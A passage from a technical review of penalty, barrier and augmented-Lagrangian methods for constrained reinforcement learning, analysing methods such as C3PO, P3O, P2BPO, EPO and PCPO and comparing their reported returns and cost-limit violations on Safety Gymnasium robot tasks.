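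The higher curvature slows the rest of training. We can see this by adding a second parameter y to the example, with a term ½y² in the objective and no effect on cost. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 1/(1 + 5k), which matches the rising curvature, still leaves 37% of the initial error in y after 100 steps and 15% after 10,000. With μ fixed at 0.3 and a step size of 1/6, that error is negligible after 100 steps. Momentum reduces this problem, and both methods above use it.

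Noise is harder to deal with, because the noise in the weight on the cost gradient also grows in proportion to k. Keeping it constant would take 10,000 times as many runs per batch at step 100 as at step 1. With a fixed batch size, the bend eventually becomes narrower than the noise and loses most of its benefit. In policy training, a sensible schedule would therefore stop narrowing the bend at a few times σ, and the remaining error would need another remedy.

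Boţ and Böhm also analyse a stochastic version, in which the width and the step size both shrink as k^(−3/2). Its expected error is of order (log k)/√k. Ignoring constants, reaching an expected error of 0.01 takes about two million steps, compared with 100 for the exact version. The step sizes sum to about 2.6 times the first one, so plain gradient steps could stall before reaching the solution. Momentum makes the effective steps large enough to avoid this.

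Boţ and Böhm's proof assumes that the estimated gradient of the smoothed term is correct on average. Sampling a few terms from a finite sum gives such an estimate, but they say it is unclear how to obtain one for more general stochastic problems. Penalizing expected cost is one of those problems, because inserting a noisy cost estimate into a curved penalty gives a biased gradient.

### Following the central path

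For the log barrier, the corresponding schedule raises t. As t increases, the barrier's optimum traces a curve, called the central path, through the safe region to the constrained solution. In the running example, the optimum is x = 0.634 at t = 2, 0.908 at t = 10 and 0.990 at t = 100.

Interior-point methods follow this path closely. According to Polyak, they multiply the barrier parameter at each step by 1/(1 − α/√n), where n is the problem size and α is a constant. The number of steps therefore grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. For a linear program, each step solves a system of linear equations, which takes about n^2.5 operations.

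Solving that system accounts for the curvature, so a steep barrier doesn't force short steps as it does in gradient descent. The curvature at the barrier's optimum is about tλ*². Kervadec and colleagues multiply t by 1.1 after each pass, which makes this curvature about ten times larger every 24 passes, so a gradient descent step size that was safe early in training will eventually be too large.

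### How C3PO approaches the limit

Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization, or C3PO, by Milosevic and colleagues, approximates the central path without computing a barrier gradient. It derives from their earlier method C-TRPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. C-TRPO measures that distance as the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence plus a multiple of a barrier divergence. Let b be the old policy's unused allowance, and let q be the share of b that the update is expected to use. The barrier divergence is then

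D_B = −q − log(1 − q).

It is about q²/2 for small q and infinite at q = 1, so no update can be expected to use the whole allowance.

Milosevic and colleagues argue that, for a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, C-TRPO's policies follow a central path as the steps become small. Each policy on this path maximises return minus 1/t times the combined divergence from the starting policy. (Their formula adds the divergence, but it must be subtracted.) As t rises along the path, the barrier's effect fades and leaves no lasting error.

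C-TRPO has two practical drawbacks. It scales poorly to large problems, and its update is undefined for a policy that exceeds the limit, so it needs a separate recovery phase that ignores reward. C3PO replaces the barrier divergence with a simpler rule. For cost increases, capping D_B is the same as capping q at some fraction w. For example, w = 0.05, the value in their experiments, corresponds to a cap on D_B of about 0.0013. C3PO enforces this cap with a hinge and adds the following term to PPO's loss:

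κ·max(0, A − min{b, w·b}),

where A is the clipped estimate of how much the update raises expected cost.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the current policy's expected cost is 15. The hinge begins at 15.5, so the update can use 0.5 of the remaining 10 units without penalty. If it uses all of this, the next hinge begins at 15.975. The remaining allowance shrinks by at most 5% per update, so it takes at least 14 updates to halve and 90 to fall to 1%. In the running example, a policy that starts at x = 0 and uses its full share each time is at x = 0.99 after 90 updates.

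If the policy exceeds the limit, b is negative and min{b, w·b} equals b, so the term becomes P3O's hinge, which penalizes the update unless it removes the whole violation. Setting w = 1 gives this hinge everywhere. C3PO can also vary κ during training, which is useful in simulation, where only the final policy has to be safe.

The gradual approach is meant to help neural policies avoid poor solutions. In a finite CMDP, many routes lead to the same optimum, but Milosevic and colleagues suggest that a neural policy that reaches the limit too early is more likely to get stuck in a safe local optimum with low reward. This is plausible, but they support it with a diagram and experiments rather than a proof. They also do not prove that C3PO's policies stay near the central path.

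C3PO keeps the kink but delays the problem until the policy is close to the limit. If the unused allowance is 0.2 and the cost estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the measured allowance is negative in 42% of batches, and the update then uses P3O's hinge at the limit. The noise also leaves some allowance unused, because C3PO lets an update use only 5% of a measured allowance but penalizes it for leaving any of a measured violation uncorrected. If every update achieved exactly the change that its hinge allows or requires, the increases and decreases in cost would balance at about 1.2 standard deviations of the cost estimate inside the limit.

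### Tightening the limit

A margin of m replaces the constraint g ≤ 0 with g + m ≤ 0 inside the penalty. This moves the bend towards the safe side without changing its curvature. For the smoothed hinge, a natural choice is m = μ. The weight on the cost gradient is then zero up to g = −μ and rises linearly to κ at the limit, g = 0.

The boundary slope is now κ, so in a convex problem the optimum is feasible whenever κ ≥ λ*. To find its position, set the slope equal to λ(u):

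κ(u + μ)/μ = λ(u), or u = −μ(1 − λ(u)/κ).

When the bend is narrow, λ(u) is close to λ*, so the optimum is about μ(1 − λ*/κ) inside the limit. In a convex problem it is never further inside than that. The objective is worse by about λ* times this distance, because λ* is the rate at which the optimal objective improves as the limit is loosened.

In the running example with κ = 1.5 and μ = 0.3, the margin moves the optimum from x = 1.167 to x = 0.917, and the objective rises from its constrained minimum of 0.5 to 0.587. For a policy with a cost limit of 25, suppose λ* = 0.5, κ = 2 and μ = 1. The expected cost is then about 24.25, and the margin lowers the return by about 0.375.

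With a margin of this size, the smoothed hinge no longer tolerates a high weight. At κ = 20 in the running example, the optimum is 0.281 inside the limit, nearly the full margin. When there are several limits, those with the smallest multipliers have the most unused allowance. For the robot with a collision multiplier of 4 and an energy multiplier of 1, κ = 8 leaves about μ/2 of the collision allowance and 7μ/8 of the energy allowance unused.

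With a margin, the penalty also starts to rise inside the limit. The constraint x ≤ 2.2 doesn't bind, for example, but the margin still moves the optimum from 2 to 1.917. A margin is awkward when the limit is small. With a limit of 0.1 and μ = 1, even a policy that never incurs a cost is on the rising part of the penalty.

A smaller margin, μλ*/κ, would put the optimum exactly on the limit. In the running example, the margin is 0.2 and the optimum is x = 1. But setting this margin requires knowing λ*.

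### Inner Moreau envelopes

Smoothing a constraint function sometimes loosens the constraint, which is the opposite of adding a margin. *Inner Moreau envelope of nonsmooth conic chance constrained optimization problems* (van Ackooij, Pérez-Aros and colleagues, 2023) studies constraints on the probability of an undesirable outcome, such as a requirement that a random quantity G stay at or below zero with probability at least 95%. The paper replaces G with its Moreau envelope inside the probability and gives conditions under which the resulting probability is smooth and solutions of the smoothed problems converge to solutions of the original.

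The envelope is never above the function it smooths, so every outcome that meets the original condition G ≤ 0 also meets the smoothed one, and some others may too. The smoothed probability is therefore at least as high as the true one, and a policy can appear to satisfy the 95% requirement when it does not.

A margin can correct this. If the slope of G never exceeds ℓ, the envelope with parameter μ is at most μℓ²/2 below G, by Boţ and Böhm's bound. Adding μℓ²/2 to the envelope therefore guarantees that every outcome satisfying the smoothed constraint also satisfies the original one. In the running example, the inner envelope of x − 1 with μ = 0.3 is x − 1.15. This moves the optimum to 1.15, and a margin of 0.15 moves it back to 1. The correction requires a bound on the slope but no estimate of λ*.

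### A shifted quadratic with a learned slope

The margin that puts the optimum on the limit can also be found by trial. In the running example, the quadratic penalty with ρ = 5 leaves a violation of 1/6. Using 1/6 as the margin and minimising again reduces the violation to 1/36. Adding 1/36 to the margin and minimising once more reduces the violation to 1/216. Adding each measured violation to the margin is the augmented Lagrangian method.

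Its usual derivation starts from an equality constraint c = 0. Polyak traces the method to Hestenes and Powell, who added both a multiplier term and a quadratic penalty to the objective:

λ̂·c + (ρ/2)·c²,

where λ̂ is the current estimate of the multiplier. To apply this to g ≤ 0, write the constraint as g + s = 0 with s ≥ 0, where s is the unused allowance, and choose the s that minimises the added terms. The quadratic is lowest at g + s = −λ̂/ρ. If g is below that value, s can make up the difference. Otherwise the best choice is s = 0. In both cases the result is

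(ρ/2)·max(0, g + λ̂/ρ)² − λ̂²/(2ρ).

The last term does not depend on the policy. What remains is a one-sided quadratic penalty with a margin of λ̂/ρ, and its boundary slope is ρ·λ̂/ρ = λ̂. The optimality equation is

λ̂ + ρu = λ(u).

If the multiplier estimate λ̂ equals λ*, the solution is u = 0 for any ρ, so the width can stay fixed. Otherwise, in a convex problem, the distance from the limit is at most |λ* − λ̂|/ρ.

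After each minimisation, the method replaces λ̂ with λ̂ + ρu, or with zero if that is negative. The new value is the slope of the penalty at the optimum just found. Each round multiplies the error in λ̂ by about p″(0)/(ρ + p″(0)), which is 1/6 in the running example and zero if the trade-off curve is straight near the limit.

A plain quadratic penalty biases the multiplier towards zero. Polyak proves that the augmented Lagrangian instead biases it towards the previous estimate λ̂, because each round maximises q(λ) − (λ − λ̂)²/(2ρ), where q is the dual function. This bias vanishes once the estimates stop changing, so no error remains. The penalty curvature stays at ρ throughout.

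### Smooth rescaling

Polyak describes a family of methods that do the same with other smooth curves. In the notation used here, they add

−λ̂δ·ψ(−g/δ)

for each constraint, where ψ is a smooth, increasing and concave function with ψ(0) = 0 and ψ′(0) = 1. Whatever the width δ, the boundary slope is λ̂. After each minimisation, the method multiplies λ̂ by ψ′(−g/δ), so the estimate always stays positive.

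With ψ(z) = log(1 + z), the added term is −λ̂δ·log(1 − g/δ), which Polyak calls a modified barrier. It is a log barrier that becomes infinite at g = δ, outside the limit. It is smooth at the constrained solution, where the ordinary barrier is infinite. It can also be used with a starting policy that exceeds the limit by less than δ.

For convex problems with a strictly feasible point and a bounded set of solutions, Polyak proves that the modified barrier's objective values converge to the constrained optimum at any fixed width δ. Under stronger conditions, once δ is small enough, each round multiplies the error by at most a constant factor below 1 that is proportional to δ. Reducing δ from round to round speeds up convergence further.

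The softplus also works with multipliers, because Polyak's log-sigmoid transformation turns the added term into a softplus with weight κ = 2λ̂, minus a constant. This weight puts the softplus optimum on the limit when λ̂ = λ*. The update sets λ̂ to the slope at the optimum, so the next κ is twice that slope. In the running example with δ = 0.1, κ goes from 1.5 to 1.89 and then 1.98.

Because the softplus slope never exceeds κ, λ̂ can at most double each round. Polyak notes that the log-sigmoid fails one of the conditions for a related scheme and fixes this by switching to a quadratic beyond a chosen violation, where the slope can keep growing.

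The table shows the violation in the running example after each minimisation, with the multiplier updated in between.

| Minimisation | Shifted quadratic, ρ = 5, first λ̂ = 0 | Modified barrier, δ = 0.3, first λ̂ = 0.5 | Softplus, δ = 0.1, first λ̂ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.128 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

### Oscillation and damping

Each row of the table requires a complete minimisation, which for a policy would mean a complete training run. In practice, constrained policy training updates λ̂ after every batch, which reintroduces the lag and oscillation of primal-dual methods. Milosevic and colleagues observed such oscillation around the limit.

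A simple model shows where the oscillation comes from. Suppose the trade-off curve is straight and the cost changes one for one with a single parameter. The weight on the cost gradient is λ̂ + ρg, so under gradient descent g changes at the rate λ* − λ̂ − ρg. Let λ̂ change at the rate αg, where α is the multiplier's learning rate. Combining the two gives

g″ + ρg′ + αg = 0,

where the primes denote derivatives with respect to training time. This is the equation of a damped spring. With ρ = 0 there is no friction, and the oscillation never dies out. With ρ ≥ 2√α it settles without oscillating. In the running example, the objective's own curvature of 1 provides some damping, so oscillation starts at α = 0.25 with ρ = 0 and at α = 9 with ρ = 5.

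So the smooth penalty is still useful alongside a learned multiplier, but it needs much less curvature than a penalty that has to enforce the limit alone. For λ* = 0.5, a smoothed hinge that keeps the violation to 0.1 needs a curvature of 5. With α = 0.01, damping needs a curvature of only ρ = 0.2, so the weight is 25 times less sensitive to errors in the cost estimate. However, correction is slower, because a small α takes longer to learn the multiplier.

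The learned multiplier also averages out noise in the cost estimates. It stops drifting only when the measured constraint value averages zero, so if the estimates are unbiased and training settles, the expected cost equals the limit on average. With the plain hinge, the noise shifted the final cost.

The quadratic term matters even more in nonconvex problems. In the earlier example, where f = −θ² and the limit is θ = 1, the Lagrangian has a maximum at the limit even with the correct multiplier, so gradient descent moves away from it. Adding the shifted quadratic with ρ above 2 makes that point a local minimum.

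In control terms, λ̂ + ρg is a proportional-integral (PI) controller. The integral part, λ̂, accumulates past violations, and the proportional part, ρg, responds to the current one. A PID controller adds a derivative part that responds to how fast the cost is changing, so it can raise the weight before the policy crosses the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed PID control of the multiplier in 2020, and Milosevic and colleagues use a method of this kind as a baseline for C3PO. The derivative part needs careful smoothing, because the difference between two independent cost estimates has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ even when the true cost has not changed.

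## What policy-training experiments found

In theory, smoothing makes training steadier, policies trained with a log barrier end below the cost limit, and policies trained with a hinge end at or near it. In some settings, experiments did find that smoothing made training steadier. But later comparisons often found that log-barrier policies usually ended over the limit and hinge policies usually ended under it.

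### The original reports

Liu and colleagues trained IPO with ten random seeds per task. In Point Gather, they also loosened the limit to 1 bomb per run while keeping the same t. The IPO agent hit about 0.25 bombs per run, while the agent trained with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which solves each update under a linear approximation of the constraint, hit about 1. IPO's result fits the formula 1/(tλ*) for the unused allowance, since a looser limit lowers λ* and t was fixed.

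Zhang and colleagues tested P3O with five seeds. The final cost was 46.18 ± 7.49 on AntCircle, where the limit was 50, and 0.51 ± 0.10 on PointGather, where the limit was 0.5. Both costs are within one reported spread of the limit, as expected with a hinge penalty.

Baohe Zhang and colleagues also used five seeds to test CSAC-LB, on a navigation task called PointGoal1 and on quadruped walking. They report high returns and strict adherence to the constraints. But CSAC-LB penalises predicted cost state by state and uses a pessimistic cost estimate, so these results are weak evidence of how its barrier would behave if applied to expected cost.

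### Barrier policies that end over the limit

Three later papers ran IPO as a baseline, and its final cost was over the limit in 18 of their 21 tasks.

Belouadah and colleagues used nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots. In five of them a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for going too fast. In the other four, a point or car robot has to reach targets and avoid hazards. Every task had a limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million training steps. The table gives return, then cost, averaged over the last 100 of 500 epochs, with 95% confidence intervals. (The average is an interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters.)

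| Task | IPO | EPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3124 ± 99; 26.6 ± 0.9 | 2755 ± 113; 13.9 ± 1.1 | 3232 ± 85; 24.5 ± 0.3 |
| Humanoid | 6270 ± 290; 30.4 ± 4.2 | 5746 ± 110; 13.1 ± 0.5 | 6497 ± 74; 18.0 ± 3.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 1826 ± 327; 23.8 ± 0.8 | 2102 ± 118; 10.9 ± 2.9 | 2008 ± 416; 15.5 ± 4.1 |
| Hopper | 186 ± 9; 27.1 ± 2.8 | 1340 ± 132; 12.1 ± 5.1 | 1692 ± 70; 7.1 ± 6.1 |
| Swimmer | 45 ± 7; 25.6 ± 1.4 | 42 ± 4; 19.2 ± 0.9 | 91 ± 56; 4.8 ± 5.1 |
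| CarButton | 1.1 ± 0.8; 34.7 ± 1.0 | 0.1 ± 0.6; 24.2 ± 1.3 | 0.7 ± 0.3; 23.4 ± 0.8 |
| CarGoal | 27.4 ± 0.8; 27.1 ± 0.6 | 25.1 ± 1.2; 25.2 ± 0.5 | 27.1 ± 0.9; 24.0 ± 0.4 |
| PointButton | 7.9 ± 1.3; 28.6 ± 0.9 | 6.4 ± 1.4; 24.3 ± 3.8 | 10.2 ± 0.2; 24.4 ± 0.3 |
| PointGoal | 23.4 ± 0.8; 27.5 ± 0.5 | 20.2 ± 1.0; 24.6 ± 1.4 | 23.8 ± 0.8; 23.7 ± 0.4 |

*P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024) reported larger violations in experiments with three seeds, about 15 million steps and the same limit of 25. IPO's final cost was 54 on an ant-running task, 77 on PointButton and 143 on CarButton. It met the limit only on Humanoid, where every method tested had zero cost.

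The formula for the barrier's optimum assumes that the policy stays inside the limit, so these results don't refute it. At an expected cost of 143, almost every batch estimate is above 25, where the logarithm is undefined. The weight on the cost gradient then depends on how the code handles an undefined logarithm. If the code caps the weight below λ*, the policy can settle over the limit, as it can with a hinge that is too weak. Belouadah and colleagues set IPO's penalty factor to 10, but they don't say how their code treats a policy over the limit. Training may also not have finished.

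### A barrier with a linear extension

Kervadec and colleagues' linear extension removes this ambiguity by defining the penalty on both sides of the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the extension to expected cost in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*. They call their method PCPO, which is also the abbreviation of an older projection method. They tested it on four speed-limited robots with six seeds, and set each limit at half the cost of an unconstrained policy. The table again gives return, then cost, with 95% confidence intervals.

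| Task (limit) | IPO | EPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1096 ± 27; 247 ± 10 | 1119 ± 106; 218 ± 62 | 1342 ± 59; 239 ± 3 |
| Walker (333) | 3138 ± 192; 344 ± 8 | 2672 ± 789; 318 ± 12 | 3572 ± 271; 313 ± 18 |
| Ant (465) | 3966 ± 193; 505 ± 25 | 2975 ± 170; 442 ± 20 | 3752 ± 228; 449 ± 8 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3835 ± 427; 476 ± 29 | 2680 ± 318; 429 ± 18 | 3747 ± 167; 432 ± 16 |

PCPO stayed 3% to 6% below its cost allowance on every task, as the theory predicts for an extended barrier whose parameter exceeds λ*. Yang and colleagues trained PCPO with four values of the barrier parameter, keeping everything else fixed. Return and cost both rose with the parameter, as they had in the IPO experiments, but most of the differences were small.

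The comparison with IPO is less clear, because PCPO changes two other things. One is the update rule:

θ_new = θ + √(2δ)·H⁻¹∇G / √(∇Gᵀ·H⁻¹·∇G),

where G is the penalised objective to be maximised, δ is the allowed Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is the curvature matrix of that divergence. Every update therefore has the same length in terms of this divergence, however large the gradient is. If a noisy cost estimate makes the barrier's weight very large, the update turns towards lower cost but does not become longer. A plain gradient step would become longer as well. The drawback is that updates do not shrink near the optimum.

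The other change is an extra reward for exploration near the limit. It is larger for actions whose cost advantage is large relative to the remaining allowance. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the cost advantage, an action that sharply raises cost earns as much extra reward as one that lowers it just as sharply. Yang and colleagues nevertheless say that the extra reward does not reward unsafe deviations. They report that both it and the barrier improve results.

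The theoretical claims for PCPO are also too strong. According to one proposition, PCPO's total violation is lower than that of any Lagrangian method by an amount that grows without bound during training. If violations count only when the cost is over the limit, this is impossible whenever the Lagrangian method stays feasible, because its total is then zero and PCPO's total cannot be negative.

The preprint, *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025), has almost the same figures for the other methods but no IPO results. The IPO runs were therefore probably added later and may have been tuned differently.

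### Hinge policies that end under the limit

Milosevic and colleagues compared P3O's hinge penalty with their own C3PO and with P2BPO, the softplus-penalty algorithm that Dey and colleagues proposed. The comparison covered eight tasks, with five seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. Each table cell gives return, then cost.

| Task | P3O (hinge) | P2BPO (softplus) | C3PO (moving hinge) |
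|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3122 ± 24; 21.2 ± 2.5 | 3269 ± 18; 32.3 ± 8.9 | 3043 ± 44; 15.0 ± 4.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 3020 ± 12; 27.0 ± 1.1 | 2928 ± 46; 26.0 ± 19.7 | 2458 ± 436; 13.3 ± 6.4 |
| Humanoid | 5492 ± 118; 4.2 ± 2.2 | 5293 ± 171; 1.5 ± 1.1 | 5389 ± 93; 1.2 ± 0.9 |
| Hopper | 1633 ± 49; 14.6 ± 1.6 | 1573 ± 85; 13.2 ± 11.7 | 1674 ± 35; 9.9 ± 1.7 |
| CarButton | 0.2 ± 0.3; 40.9 ± 18.2 | 6.1 ± 0.9; 125 ± 14 | 2.3 ± 0.7; 53.4 ± 22.3 |
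| PointGoal | 5.7 ± 0.3; 17.1 ± 6.2 | 25.9 ± 0.2; 39.6 ± 5.7 | 23.8 ± 0.9; 37.9 ± 1.7 |
| RacecarCircle | 0.9 ± 0.1; 13.1 ± 4.6 | 15.7 ± 7.5; 5.5 ± 8.0 | 25.9 ± 5.1; 5.0 ± 1.7 |
| PointPush | 0.7 ± 0.6; 14.1 ± 9.4 | 1.1 ± 0.5; 43.8 ± 28.9 | 4.5 ± 2.6; 20.2 ± 10.0 |

P3O ended under the limit on six of the eight tasks, often by a wide margin, and on seven of eight in Dey and colleagues' comparison. Noisy cost estimates could explain these results, because they make a policy trained with a heavily weighted hinge penalty settle below the limit, by about 1.6 standard deviations of the noise at κ = 20λ*. At that weight, the 10-unit margin on Hopper would imply a standard deviation of about 6. None of the papers reports this standard deviation, so noise is only a plausible explanation.

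Noise can't easily explain the very low returns on PointGoal and RacecarCircle. On PointGoal, P3O earned 5.7, while C-TRPO, the trust-region method that C3PO builds on, earned 19.3 and also stayed within the limit. Dey and colleagues found a low return of 6.2 for P3O on the same task. These policies may have become stuck in the safe, low-reward optima that Milosevic and colleagues describe.

C3PO did much better on RacecarCircle, with a return of 25.9 at a cost of 5.0, which supports the idea of approaching the limit gradually. But P3O had higher returns on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, and C3PO's cost on PointGoal was 37.9. Milosevic and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they say that C3PO consistently achieves higher returns than earlier PPO penalty methods and keeps more strictly to the constraints. They also changed the penalty weight from P3O's recommended value to 30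 for the comparison.

### Two very different results for the softplus

P2BPO violated five of the eight limits in the table above, and its cost on CarButton was five times the limit. In Dey and colleagues' own tests, P2BPO ended with a cost of 24 on the same kind of task. The penalty weight probably explains most of this difference.

Dey and colleagues define a penalty weight that increases after a violation and decreases when the policy is below the limit. But their final objective omits this weight and adds the softplus with a weight of 1. Milosevic and colleagues suspect that the missing weight caused the high costs in their runs. With a weight of 1, the coefficient on the cost gradient would never exceed 1, however large the violation, compared with 20 for P3O. That coefficient is too small whenever λ* is above 1. The delivery robot, for example, would settle at a speed of about 2.5 instead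 of 1.

The scale of the constraint weakens the penalty further. As in P3O, the formula multiplies the constraint value by 1−γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99, so a softplus with a width of 1 in these units has a width of 100 units of cost. Its slope would be 0.44 for a policy with zero cost, 0.50 at the limit of 25 and 0.73 at a cost of 125. Such a penalty hardly distinguishes safe policies from unsafe ones. Dey and colleagues choose the width by binary search, so the width in their runs may have been much smaller.

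If P2BPO's code does multiply the softplus by the changing weight, it learns the weight in the same way as a Lagrange multiplier. The weight then stops changing only when the average cost equals the limit, which happens at a weight of 2λ*. The results are consistent with this. On the six tasks where both methods had costs near the limit of 25, P2BPO's cost was between 22 and 27 and always closer to the limit than P3O's. P2BPO also earned more reward than P3O on all eight tasks.

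However, the higher returns are not clear evidence that smoothing helps. On Humanoid, both methods ended with zero cost, so P3O's hinge was inactive at the end of training, yet P3O earned a return of 2562 and P2BPO earned 4632. Earlier effects of the penalty or other differences between the two algorithms must account for this gap. The confidence intervals measure variation across 128 test episodes, not across training seeds.

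Their theorem gives little help in choosing the weight. It is essentially Li and colleagues' upper bound for the softplus with κ = 1, and it does not bound the violation.

### Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization

EPO has another adaptive penalty. According to Belouadah and colleagues' account, a small neural network called the Penalty Metric Network adjusts the mixture

(1/μ)·(α·v + (1−α)·v²), where v = max(0, g).

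The number α is between 0 and 1, and μ decreases during training. The linear part acts near the limit, and the quadratic part makes the penalty rise faster for large violations. Just outside the limit, the penalty's slope is α/μ, so in a convex problem the penalty is exact once α/μ exceeds λ*.

Without noise, this mixture would never push a policy's cost below a binding limit. But EPO ended below the limit on 12 of 13 tasks in the two comparisons above, and its cost on the other task was 25.2. Gao and colleagues' softplus version fits this result better, because its optimum moves further below the limit as μ falls. A growing weight combined with noisy cost estimates would also push the policy's cost below the limit.

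EPO's cost was furthest below the limit on Belouadah and colleagues' speed-limited robots, where it was between 10.9 and 19.2. On their navigation tasks, its cost was always within 1 unit of the limit. The difference could be due to the multipliers, which vary between tasks, or to EPO's normalisation of the constraint value, which changes the smoothing width in units of cost.

The unused allowance probably explains only part of EPO's lower returns. On Ant, EPO earned 2755 at a cost of 13.9. In Milosevic and colleagues' runs with the same limit, C-TRPO earned 3019 at a cost of 13.2, so a higher return was possible at about the same cost.

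### Whether smoothing steadies training

The clearest evidence comes from comparing PPO-Lag and APPO. Both add a learned multiplier to PPO, and APPO also adds the shifted quadratic penalty of an augmented Lagrangian. Belouadah and colleagues used the same network size, batch size, policy learning rate, initial multiplier and multiplier learning rate for both, so the quadratic penalty should account for much of the difference between them.

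After a violation, cost took an average of 12.3 epochs to return to the limit with PPO-Lag and 4.3 with APPO across the nine tasks. APPO was faster on every task except PointButton, where the two were almost equal. On HalfCheetah, recovery took 26.3 epochs with PPO-Lag and 3.2 with APPO. APPO also had narrower confidence intervals for the final cost, for example ±0.5 on PointGoal, compared with ±1.6 for PPO-Lag. These results show the damping that the spring equation predicts.

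But the quadratic penalty did not reduce the total time spent over the limit. PPO-Lag averaged 115 violations per run and APPO averaged 117. These figures must count violating epochs, because PPO-Lag's 122 violations on Ant could not each have lasted 14 epochs in a 500-epoch run. APPO therefore had about three times as many separate violations, each about a third as long. Frequent, short violations are natural when a learned multiplier holds the average cost at the limit, because even small fluctuations repeatedly take the policy over it. Yang and colleagues' APPO runs ended within about 1% of each limit.

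CSPO, with its steepness-scaled quadratic, averaged 78 violating epochs, about a third fewer than APPO. It took an average of 4.5 epochs to recover, so scaling by steepness did not speed up recovery overall. It recovered faster than APPO on six tasks but more slowly on Ant, Humanoid and especially HalfCheetah, where it took 8.2 epochs.

CSPO's final cost was below the limit on all nine tasks. On Hopper and Swimmer, its cost was below 8, yet it had the highest return of the three methods in the first table. Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.85 for the speed-limited robots and α = 0.3 for navigation, so some of the advantage may come from tuning. An automatic rule that sets α in proportion to the violation controlled costs about as well but did not consistently improve returns.

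There is no comparable evidence that smoothing a fixed hinge makes training more stable. In Milosevic and colleagues' results, final costs varied more with the softplus than with the hinge on five of eight tasks. But the penalty weight was apparently missing, which makes those runs a poor test.

### Separating smoothing from other differences

Two papers can get very different results from the same algorithm on the same task. On Hopper, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds, P3O reached a reward of 1633 at a cost of 14.6 in Milosevic and colleagues' runs, but 1255 at a cost of 24.4 in Belouadah and colleagues'. On PointGoal, PPO-Lag reached a reward of 9.4 in the first paper and 21.8 in the second, at almost the same cost. These gaps are as large as many differences between methods, so comparisons between papers can't reliably measure the effect of a penalty's shape. Differences in how the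 papers average results may explain part of the gaps.

A fixed penalty weight also suits some tasks better than others. In Milosevic and colleagues' results, going from a constrained policy to unconstrained PPO gained about 2.6 units of return per extra unit of cost on Ant and about 0.27 on PointGoal. In a convex problem, λ* at the cost limit is at least this average gain for the best policies, so the true multipliers could differ by a similar factor. Rescaling the advantages changes these values but may not make them equal. None of the papers reports λ*, although training at two nearby limits would give an estimate.

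Among these papers, Yang and colleagues' test of four barrier parameter values comes closest to varying only the smoothing, but the parameter changes both the sharpness of the bend and the maximum weight on the cost gradient. None of the comparisons replaces a hinge with a smooth version while keeping the penalty weight, update rule and treatment of infeasible policies the same.

The results also do not include the variance of the policy gradient. Final costs and recovery times measure it only indirectly, because they also depend on the step size, the learned multiplier and the noise in the reported costs. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each epoch in Belouadah and colleagues' experiments contains only 20 episodes, so the measured cost can cross the limit even when the expected cost has not changed. A direct test would train P3O with several smoothing widths at a fixed κ and record the weight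 on the cost gradient for repeated batches from the same policy.
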